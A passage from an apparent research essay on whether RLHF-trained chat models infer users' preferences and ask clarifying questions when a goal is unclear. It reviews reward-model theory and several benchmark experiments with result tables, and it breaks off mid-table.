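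The premise that conversations contain evidence of the goal is more secure, although it depends on assumptions about how people behave. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* builds on a proof that nobody can deduce a person's goals from behaviour alone if that person may be irrational. Its example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. In principle, Kasparov could have been trying to lose and chosen his moves badly. People reject this explanation because they know how chess champions behave, and the essay proposes that language models can supply such background assumptions. Raters and models share many of them, so both will usually read a remark about a busy board in the same way. However, a user's first message may contain so little evidence that even a perfect reader would remain unsure.

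### One score for people with different goals

If a conversation doesn't show which kind of user is asking, the reward model's single score has to combine the judgements of people with different goals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to another response. If there are only two responses, the majority's choice ranks first.

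This can rank the wrong response highest. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain medical question are specialists and 40% are beginners. The model can answer in technical or plain language, and the two groups value the answers as follows.

| | Technical answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to specialists (60%) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to beginners (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.94 |
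| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the technical answer wins. But an assistance agent that had to answer immediately would choose plain language, because specialists lose little from it and beginners gain a lot.

More evidence about the user does not immediately remove the problem. If the user mentions a hospital, the probability that they are a specialist might rise to 0.8. The plain answer is still better, with an expected value of 0.92 against 0.8 for the technical answer. The technical answer becomes better only when the probability passes about 0.91, but it wins the vote once the probability passes 0.5. Between those points, a policy trained on the votes gives the worse answer even if it estimates the probability perfectly, because it does not account for how much each group would lose.

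No method of analysing the votes can fix this in every case. If beginners valued the technical answer at 0.95 instead of 0, everyone would vote as before, but the technical answer's mean value would rise to 0.98, making it the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank responses by their mean value.

Inconsistent raters can help. Suppose each person chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with the values in the table as scores. Specialists barely prefer the technical answer, so they would choose it only 52% of the time, while beginners would choose plain language 73% of the time. The plain answer would win 58% of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the two rankings agree when differences between people act like random noise of the same kind for every response. The rankings can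 differ when one group cares much more than another about a particular choice.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. If a student writes that their family can't afford tuition, the context is no longer hidden. A reward model could then learn to favour a response that mentions the grants, provided its training data include enough such conversations.

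Siththaranjan and colleagues also found effects of hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both sets of comparisons gets no input indicating which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chat model into giving a harmful response. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data.

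To address this, they trained the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates a conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the rate to 20% in one version and 13% in another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to different preferences in context, because a single static model often generalises poorly to unseen kinds of preference.

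### Rewards that stop after one turn

A reward model usually reads the whole conversation up to and including the response it scores. Each entry in HH-RLHF, for example, consists of a conversation, two alternatives for the assistant's final response and a label for the preferred one. Evidence of the user's preferences in earlier turns can therefore affect the score, but the user's next message cannot, because the entry ends with the response.

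This makes a large difference to the value of asking a question. The table below takes the values of answering and asking from the report-shortening example and adds the value of asking if reward stops after one turn. A question alone doesn't give the user a shortened report, so that value is −0.1, the penalty for asking.

| Evidence so far | Answer now | Ask, whole conversation counts | Ask, one turn counts |
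|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Plus the board's two minutes | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Plus "all the tables must stay" | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

When one turn counts, the model should never ask, however unsure it is.

In the theory of meta-learning, the value of exploration also depends on the length of an episode. Ortega and colleagues define the value of an action as the expected sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if the information it gathers can raise the reward later in the same episode. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained had 20 steps in which to benefit from what they learned. A policy that is rewarded for only one response has no such opportunity, so their results do not suggest that it would learn to explore.

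Raters can partly make up for this by looking ahead, since they may favour a clarifying question that would probably lead to a better answer. If raters correctly judged the question in the example to be worth 0.9, one-turn training would favour asking in the same cases as training on whole conversations. But they would have to predict the user's reply and the model's next response, neither of which they see. A rater who considers questions polite might value every one at 0.7. The policy would then ask whenever its best guess had less than a 70% chance of being right, even if asking inconvenienced the user much less, or mistakes were much easier to correct, than in this example. Some experiments avoid the need for such predictions by scoring a response according to the turns that follow it.

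Imitating good responses, the stage before reward training, doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask either. Ortega and colleagues analyse a network that learns to copy experts who know the hidden $\theta$, which the network does not. The ideal copy chooses each action with the probability that an expert would have chosen it, given the evidence so far. In the report example, if the demonstrators knew which version they wanted, the copy would write a summary 60% of the time and a tightened version 40% of the time. It would be right in 52% of cases, which is worse than always writing the summary. It would also never ask, because the demonstrators had no need to. Developers can change this by including demonstrations in which the writer does not know the goal and asks a question.

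### Many programs fit the same training

Scoring a single turn still strongly rewards a policy for using the evidence it already has. In the report example, the best policy that ignores what users say about their readers always writes a summary, and is right 60% of the time. A policy that writes a summary if the user mentions the board, and otherwise tightens the wording, is right 84% of the time. Training therefore favours the second policy by 0.24 per conversation. That advantage shrinks if few training conversations contain such a remark, and disappears if the same response would suit both goals. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that uncertainty about a hidden state need not hurt performance unless the possible states call for conflicting actions.

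Rohin Shah has raised a more basic objection. Training searches for a program, encoded in the network's weights, that performs well, and this program later responds to users. Developers constrain how it behaves on the training inputs, but they don't design how it reasons. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them track uncertainty about what a person wants and reduce it by observing that person.

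Reward training may not distinguish between inferring a user's goal and following fixed rules. Suppose one program for shortening reports estimates how likely each goal is, while another writes a summary if the user mentions a board and tightens the wording if the user mentions lawyers. If every training conversation contains exactly one of these remarks, both programs can earn the same reward. Their responses may differ when a user mentions both groups or writes that the board has complained about summaries.

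Shah's objection concerns which solution training finds, so showing that transformers are capable of Bayesian inference does not answer it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction about its own theorem, which shows that a transformer with suitable internal representations can make approximately Bayesian predictions. The evidence that trained models learn such a solution comes from the paper's experiments, on tasks the models had memorised during training.

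The best reply to Shah's objection starts from a proof in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) that an agent whose average results are close to the best possible must keep something like a posterior in its memory. The older theory showed only that an agent *can* act optimally by using a posterior. The new result relies on the fact that an agent has to act the same way after any two histories that its memory does not distinguish. If the histories call for different actions and the wrong action earns much less reward, the agent must lose reward after at least one of them. A policy that treats "the board has two minutes" and "lawyers will check every clause" as equivalent will write the wrong version for many users. A program that ignores important evidence therefore can't have low average losses.

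Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task from different random weights, and all of them converged on nearly the same Bayesian behaviour. In the episodes published as illustrations, the networks kept behaving this way for 30 steps, though they had trained on only 20. This suggests that training does not pick at random among the programs that fit. However, the tasks were simple, and the researchers warn that their conclusion holds only if an optimal policy is available to the network and training reaches it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the optimum "very strong".

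The reply succeeds for familiar conversations in which the evidence matters. It does not rule out the program with two rules, which also distinguishes the histories it needs to. Nor does it cover unusual conversations, because they hardly affect an average over training inputs. Shah was concerned with safety, where unusual situations may matter most. The question here is mainly about ordinary conversations, so the objection weakens the claim that chat models will behave *as if* they infer preferences less than it weakens any claim about how they do it.

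### A best guess, with little reason to resolve doubt

The reward training itself pushes a policy towards committing to one interpretation. The objective that RLHF maximises, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Korbak interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence about human preferences. That inference happens during training and concerns which responses people prefer in general, so it differs from working out what one user wants.

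According to the formula, the weaker the penalty, the closer the policy comes to always acting on its best guess about the user, even when the reward model accurately estimates the uncertainty. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write a summary or a tightened report, and that the reward model, trained on users' own choices, scores the summary 0.41 higher given only the request. If $\beta$ is 1, the policy writes a summary 60% of the time, which matches the posterior. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it writes one about 98% of the time.

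Writing the summary every time is the right choice when the model has to answer immediately and the reward reflects what users value. An assistance agent that could learn nothing more would do the same. If the user is still there to answer a question, the assistance agent would ask, but training on single responses gives the policy little incentive to do so.

The argument therefore supports some of the four conditions for preference inference much better than others. Chat models should respond to cues about the user's goal and weigh common cues roughly according to their strength, but they should be less reliable with rare cues and unfamiliar combinations. Their responses should follow the user's goal to the extent that raters recognised and rewarded it. The argument does not imply that they will ask questions when the answers are worth the trouble of asking, unless raters anticipate that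 benefit or the reward covers later turns.

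## Whether chat models update on what users reveal

If reward training produces preference inference, a chat model's responses should fit a user better as the conversation reveals more about them. When they don't, the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion from what the user said or did (a failure of inference), overlooked the relevant part of a long conversation (a failure of retrieval), or worked out what the user wants but failed to act on it. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these failures, but several experiments include comparisons that can. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

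### Learning from a user's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested inference with the five-round flight-recommendation game that Tsvilodub and colleagues later reused. In each round, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The user then says which flight they prefer, but never why, so the model must infer their preferences from their choices. The team adapted the game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which users described the flight they wanted in words.

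Each simulated user gives every feature one of five weights, ranging from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. The user always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. Four features with five possible weights each make 625 combinations, and the team left out the user with no preferences.

With only 624 possible users, a small program can calculate the ideal Bayesian recommendation. It first treats every user as equally likely, then after each round rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. Suppose the options are a ten-hour flight with two stops for \$100, a four-hour direct flight for \$750 and a seven-hour flight with one stop for \$370. Someone who picks the direct flight can't care only about a low price. They may want a short flight, few stops or even an expensive ticket, since some users in the game prefer higher prices.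 The program averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights, without telling it whether it was right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Model released | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
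| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 40% | 42% |
| Human participants | – | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | – | 58% | 81% |

The ideal assistant gained 23 points between the first round and the last, while most of the models gained little. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, gaining 13 points, more than the human participants did. Gemma 2 9B did no better after 30 rounds than after five, so slow learning doesn't explain its weak results. Asking it to reason step by step also made little difference.

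The untuned models did much better with 500 real people than with simulated users, but they still didn't improve from round to round. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better results to people's predictable tastes. Most travellers want a cheap flight, so a model can often guess right without learning anything about the individual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* likewise says that untuned models fall back on simple assumptions, such as everyone wanting the cheapest option. With simulated users, Gemma was less accurate the further their tastes were from its starting assumptions. A high satisfaction rate among typical users is therefore weak evidence that a model is inferring anything from the conversation.

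Models may also be able to learn more from ordinary language than the flight game suggests. The team tried a shopping version with real product descriptions, in which a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Over five rounds, the untuned Gemma 2 9B improved from 46% to 54% and Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 59%, though Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed. Part of the difficulty with flights is probably weighing four numbers against one another.

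### Knowing a preference without using it

To separate what the models inferred from what they recommended, Qiu and colleagues also asked them directly about the user, for example how much the user cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used the ideal assistant's decision rule to choose a flight based on the answers. After five rounds, this raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models had learned more about the user than their own recommendations showed. Qwen 2.5 7B had not, and its accuracy fell from 37% to 34%.

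The researchers then gave Gemma a written version of the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's preferences. Gemma's recommendations were right 38% of the time, compared with 37% without it. Gemma would therefore have played this game badly even if it had inferred the user's preferences perfectly. But its inference was also poor. Recommendations based on its stated beliefs would have been right only 48% of the time, compared with 81% for the ideal assistant's beliefs.

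Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined the same untuned Gemma model and found almost no trace of the user's preferences in its activations while it was choosing a flight. This result and the better answers to direct questions would both make sense if Gemma works out a user's taste for cheap flights only when someone asks about it.

### What training on an ideal assistant's guesses changes

Qiu and colleagues next fine-tuned two copies of each of three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations. One copy learned from users' actual choices, and the other from the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the two Gemma copies.

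| Model (all 2024) | Untuned, after five rounds | Trained on users' actual choices | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns more from the ideal assistant's guesses than from correct answers because each guess depends only on the evidence available, so the model can learn how the evidence leads to the guess. Early in a conversation, the right flight often depends on tastes that the user has not yet revealed, and no rule could predict it from that evidence. A perfect learner with unlimited data should reach much the same recommendations from either kind of training, because the user's choices would average out to the right probabilities. These models fell well short of that, and the team saw no significant improvement from adding more training conversations.

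Wrong answers don't help in themselves, since Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on comparisons between responses. Gemma reached 66% when the preferred response was the ideal assistant's guess and the rejected one was a random alternative. Training on comparisons can therefore teach a model to update, provided the comparisons favour the response the evidence supports.

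The skill carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the Gemma model trained to imitate the ideal assistant chose the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 37% for the untuned model, and the right product 73% of the time, compared with 54%. With real people, the models trained this way beat the ideal assistant. The ideal assistant rules out any preferences that would have led to a different choice, so a single careless choice can make it discard the user's true preferences permanently.

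These small models could therefore learn to update, but their original training had not taught them to do it well in this game.

### Finding the evidence that applies

A preference often holds only in some circumstances. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give the example of a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one collaborator and computational methods with another. Their benchmark contains 756 histories, each with eight conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In each conversation, the user mentions a circumstance, such as a collaborator, and criticises the assistant's drafts until one satisfies their preference in that circumstance. The new request mentions a circumstance from the history but not the preference that goes with it.

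The model sees the whole history, about 8,000 tokens on average, and has to state the preference that applies. A second model splits the true and inferred preferences into separate requirements and compares them. *Recall* is the share of the true requirements that the first model inferred, and *precision* is the share of its inferred requirements that are correct. If a user wants numbered steps and a check after each section, and the model infers numbered steps and a friendly tone, both are 50%.

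Kim and colleagues tested ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) did best, with 49% precision and 65% recall. When the researchers removed every conversation that didn't involve the relevant preference, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. GPT-4o's (2024) precision rose from 37% to 57%. Irrelevant conversations caused many of the errors, but even without them no model reached 70% precision.

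In a second task, the models had to write a response that satisfied the preference, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 10. A third condition gave the models the true preference directly.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | True preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4.93 | 6.96 | 8.84 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 6.46 | 7.79 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 7.16 | 8.61 | 9.63 |
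| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 7.68 | 8.95 | 9.66 |

Each step across the table removes one source of failure. GPT-4o's score rose by 1.33 points when it no longer had to find the right conversations, and by another 1.41 when it no longer had to infer the preference from them. That left it 0.80 points short of a perfect score. Acting on a known preference was the smallest problem here, but it was a serious one for Gemma in the flight game. The difference probably comes from the kind of preference. A request for numbered steps is easy to follow once identified, but weights for price, duration and stops still have to be used in a calculation.

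Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had applied a preference from the wrong circumstance in 86% of its inferences. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, and in another 50% it used only common sense or information already in the new request.

Most models did best when the user had changed their mind partway through the history, which the researchers had expected to be harder. GPT-4o's combined score for precision and recall was 48% on these histories, compared with 42% on the basic ones. The higher score could reflect an ability to overturn an earlier conclusion, which is part of posterior-like updating, but simply relying on the most recent evidence would produce the same pattern. The models generally did better when the relevant conversations came last, and in these histories they tended to come last.

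### Preferences that users state and models forget

Some failures occur even when the user states a preference outright, so the model has nothing to infer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions. For example, a user might say they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote each question so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference, and put unrelated exchanges from real chat logs between the two. Each preference appears in three forms, one stated outright and two only implied.

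When users stated a preference outright, models from 2023 and 2024 respected it about 80% of the time if a relevant question followed immediately. The figure fell below 30% after five unrelated turns and was close to zero after 300. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the responses, and the researchers found errors in 5% of the 200 judgements they checked.

Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without restating them. The results below are for questions about choosing restaurants while travelling.

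| Model (all 2024) | 10 turns later | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns later | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always found and applied the preference when given a reminder, but rarely did so without one. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that the model could not find the preference. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, could still find it after 300 turns but seldom did so without a reminder.

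An assistant agent would not need the reminder, because every earlier message would already have updated its posterior. Each message would then affect every later choice it was relevant to. A chat model has the same messages in its input, but it has to recognise that a remark about jazz matters for a question about New Orleans.

PrefEval also distinguishes between types of wrong answer. A model may give generic advice as if the user had never stated a preference, invent a different preference, or acknowledge the right one but fail to act on it, recommending something that violates it. A response that avoids a violation but doesn't help the user also counts as wrong.

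Models can also struggle when a user reveals a task's requirements gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave the models one piece per turn. The models did worse than when they received the same information in a single message. They often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept them when later messages should have changed them. No unrelated conversation hid the evidence, so the difficulty lay mainly in revising an earlier answer.

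Users can compensate for these failures by repeating themselves, so the failures are easy to miss if only completed tasks are counted. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, built a system that stores users' preferences and learns from their reactions which ones to show the model. It completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative, and most of its benefit was that simulated users put in less effort and ran out of time less often.

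### Keeping the hypotheses outside the model

If a chat model updates poorly on its own, a program built around it can track the user's possible goals. How much this improves the results gives some indication of how much evidence the model was failing to use.

Choudhury and colleagues tested their program, BED-LLM, on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify an animal, celebrity or object by asking yes-or-no questions. The player has to narrow down the possibilities as evidence comes in, though the hidden answer isn't a preference. The program asks a model for a varied list of candidates. It then has the same model check each candidate against every answer so far, discards any that conflict, and treats the rest as equally likely. Next, it asks the question that should reveal the most about which candidate is right.

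BED-LLM identified 93% of the animals with GPT-4o, compared with 45% when the researchers simply prompted the model to play. Some of this gain came from better questions. To isolate the effect of updating, the researchers chose questions the same way but replaced the checked list with whatever candidates GPT-4o produced from the conversation.

| Hidden answer | GPT-4o, prompted to play | BED-LLM | BED-LLM with unchecked candidates |
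|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 45% | 93% | 25% |
| Celebrity | 45% | 86% | 52% |
| Object | 34% | 64% | 19% |

GPT-4o had a record of every answer and did the checking itself, so missing knowledge does not explain why it tended to propose candidates that contradicted earlier answers. The theory of implicit Bayesian inference predicts that such candidates will drop out on their own as the conversation goes on, but with GPT-4o they often didn't. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations when the program has to learn a simulated user's tastes.

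BED-LLM either keeps a hypothesis or discards it. A program that gives hypotheses different weights can also lower the weight of one that the evidence makes less likely but doesn't rule out. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five written hypotheses about what a user prefers, such as short practical answers or broad explanations. Each time the user chooses among several responses, a language model estimates how much someone who fitted each hypothesis would like each response. From these estimates, the program calculates how probable the user's choice was under each hypothesis, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability, following Bayes' rule.

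Shen and colleagues ran HyperTrace on GPT-5, a 2025 model, and compared it with other methods, most of which used the same model. Their main data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which real people from many countries chose among chat models' responses. For 50 of these people, each method predicted the person's next choice from their earlier ones. After 20 turns, HyperTrace was right 61% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that kept a running summary of the user's preferences and 52% for GPT-5 with only the five latest turns in its prompt.

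That last figure was 7 points higher than on the first turn, which suggests that GPT-5 did some updating of its own, although the first-turn score is imprecise because it comes from 50 people. On a second dataset, with simulated users, GPT-5 given the five latest turns stayed at 29%, while HyperTrace reached 38%.

Much of HyperTrace's advantage comes from deciding what counts as evidence and which topics it applies to, not from the weights alone. When the researchers kept the five weighted hypotheses but removed the long-term store of earlier ones, accuracy on PRISM fell to 55%, almost the same as with the running summary. It fell to 51% when they removed a filter that skips turns with no useful evidence about preferences, such as greetings, which had skipped about half of all turns. Models in *CUPID* also had trouble judging where a preference applied, and often used one from the wrong conversation.

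*Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that comparing hypotheses explicitly helps. Its shopping assistant estimates how likely the user's words would be if they wanted a particular item and if they didn't. Removing this comparison lowered the accuracy of the assistant's first recommendation from 39% to 32% on one dataset and from 39% to 34% on another. Since the researchers had trained the model specifically for this task, the result is stronger evidence about the method than about ordinary chat models.

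If an outside program improves a model's results, the model had left some usable evidence unused, though it may have used the rest. These programs also call the model repeatedly for each turn of the conversation, which gives it many more chances to think. A model that reasons at length before answering might do some of the same checking itself. Asking GPT-4o to write down what it had established before each question raised its success with animals from 45% to 62%, which closed about a third of the gap to BED-LLM. The two best models at inferring preferences in *CUPID*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, can both reason at length before answering. But o3-mini, another reasoning model from 2025, did worse than GPT-4o on that task, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better updating. GPT-5 is the newest model that these experiments tested for updating without an outside program, and current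 models may do considerably better.

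## Whether chat models ask when the goal is unclear

An assistance agent and a model that is good at guessing the user's goal can give the same responses when the conversation makes that goal clear. If doubt remains, only the assistance agent asks questions when the answers would help enough to justify asking. Training on single responses does little to encourage such questions, so chat models should fall furthest short of assistance agents in asking them.

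### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and rewritten them as 2,460 more specific questions, one for each reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The other 425 had a single reading.

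Each model did two tasks. In the first, it responded to a question, and another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the second, it only judged whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows the results when the models had no supporting documents.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
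|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

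Most of the models correctly labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it, and suggest that they were trained not to show it because raters reward direct answers.

The second column weakens the claim that the models can tell which questions are ambiguous. GPT-4.1 called 76% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 52% of the clear ones. So the annotators agreed with 66% of its "ambiguous" labels, compared with the 57.5% expected from picking questions at random. The figure was 71% for Claude Sonnet and 58% for Qwen2.5 14B, which was barely better than chance. Some of the supposedly clear questions that models called ambiguous may have real ambiguities that the annotators missed. Even so, most of these models were weak at identifying which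 questions needed clarifying.

The claim that the models don't show it when they recognize ambiguity depends on the instructions they were given. In the answering task, the models were told to answer, which gave them a reason not to ask. The prompt for the judging task defined ambiguity and requested a list of possible readings, which may have led the models to analyze the question in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. Similarly, Gemma's recommendations in the flight game reflected less about the user than its answers to direct questions did.

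The models asked for clarification even less often when they also received Wikipedia passages. Their average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude Haiku's rate of asking about them fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. A passage about the 1982 film makes it easier to answer a question about Annie, but it doesn't show which film the user meant.

Small differences between the models may mean little, because GPT-5 nano's labels were not fully consistent. On clear questions, GPT-5 nano recorded an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses and no refusals or clarifying questions, but it labelled only 93.4% of the responses as plain answers. Under its instructions, the two figures should match. The tested models are also old. None of the OpenAI models is newer than GPT-4.1 (2025), and Su and Cardie describe the Claude models as version 3.5, though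 one of their tables lists identifiers for version 4.5.

### When a guess is good enough

Guessing instead of asking is sometimes reasonable. Someone who wanted the star of the 2014 film and gets the one from 1982 can correct the model in a few words, and when correction is that easy, guessing is worthwhile even if the model is quite unsure. The model can also name all three actresses and their films. GPT-5 nano had no separate label for such a response, so it would have counted as an ordinary answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also mention giving several answers when a question has only a few readings. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had 4.3 readings on average, so covering every reading would often make the response long.

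A question can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer yet. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions such as "originality", which in an essay could mean new ideas or an unusual style or structure. They point out that people may discover which of these matters to them only after seeing the description applied to examples. In that case, a draft may reveal more about the user's goal than a question would.

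The AmbigQA results therefore show that these models rarely asked, but they don't show how often the models should have asked. Comparing the models with people in the same conversations gives a better standard.

### Preference training and the habit of answering

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared messages written by people and by GPT-3.5 in 100 conversations from each of three collections. In the first, people gave emotional support. In the second, teachers taught English, and in the third, one paid crowd worker tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then checked the human and model messages for three *grounding acts*, which is what linguists call ways of establishing mutual understanding: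 clarifying something the other person said, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. Supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages and asked follow-up questions in 28%, while GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification and asked follow-up questions in 11%. People asked for clarification in only a few per cent of messages, even though understanding the other person is central to these tasks, so a low rate alone is not evidence of poor judgement. But GPT-3.5 asked much less often than people did, and its few clarifying questions hardly ever came where a person had asked one.

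To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it throughout. Fine-tuning on example conversations had no clear effect on how well its grounding acts matched people's. Direct preference optimization then made the match steadily worse, with an average correlation of −0.79 between the number of training steps and agreement with people.

Agreement measures whether a model asks at the same points as people, not how often it asks. Mistral's rate of clarifying questions was 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error, while its follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages. Preference training disrupted the timing of Mistral's questions more than it reduced their frequency. But in a set of Llama models trained on human comparisons, grounding acts did become rarer, by an average of 7%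 or 12% depending on the training method.

One possible reason is in the comparisons used to train Mistral, where Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This fits the argument that judges who see only a single turn undervalue questions. However, the count included every kind of question, and responses with questions may have been rejected for other reasons, such as being less complete.

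When told to ask if necessary, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11% and far above the supporters' 28%. The timing of these questions matched people's only slightly better than before, and the timing of its new clarifying questions matched people's worse than chance.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

If judges undervalue questions because they never see what follows, showing them the next turns should help. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters reply to a model's clarifying question and read its next response before comparing the question with a direct answer. Their experiments used simulated users in place of raters.

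Suppose four people ask which country won the most recent football world cup, and three of them mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies those three. Asking which sport they mean, then answering each person correctly, satisfies all four, so the question wins the comparison. If the question and the direct answer satisfy the same number of people, the direct answer wins, which discourages pointless questions.

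Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models on such comparisons. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well each system's answers matched the expected ones.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
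| Always asks, trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the answers that follow | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

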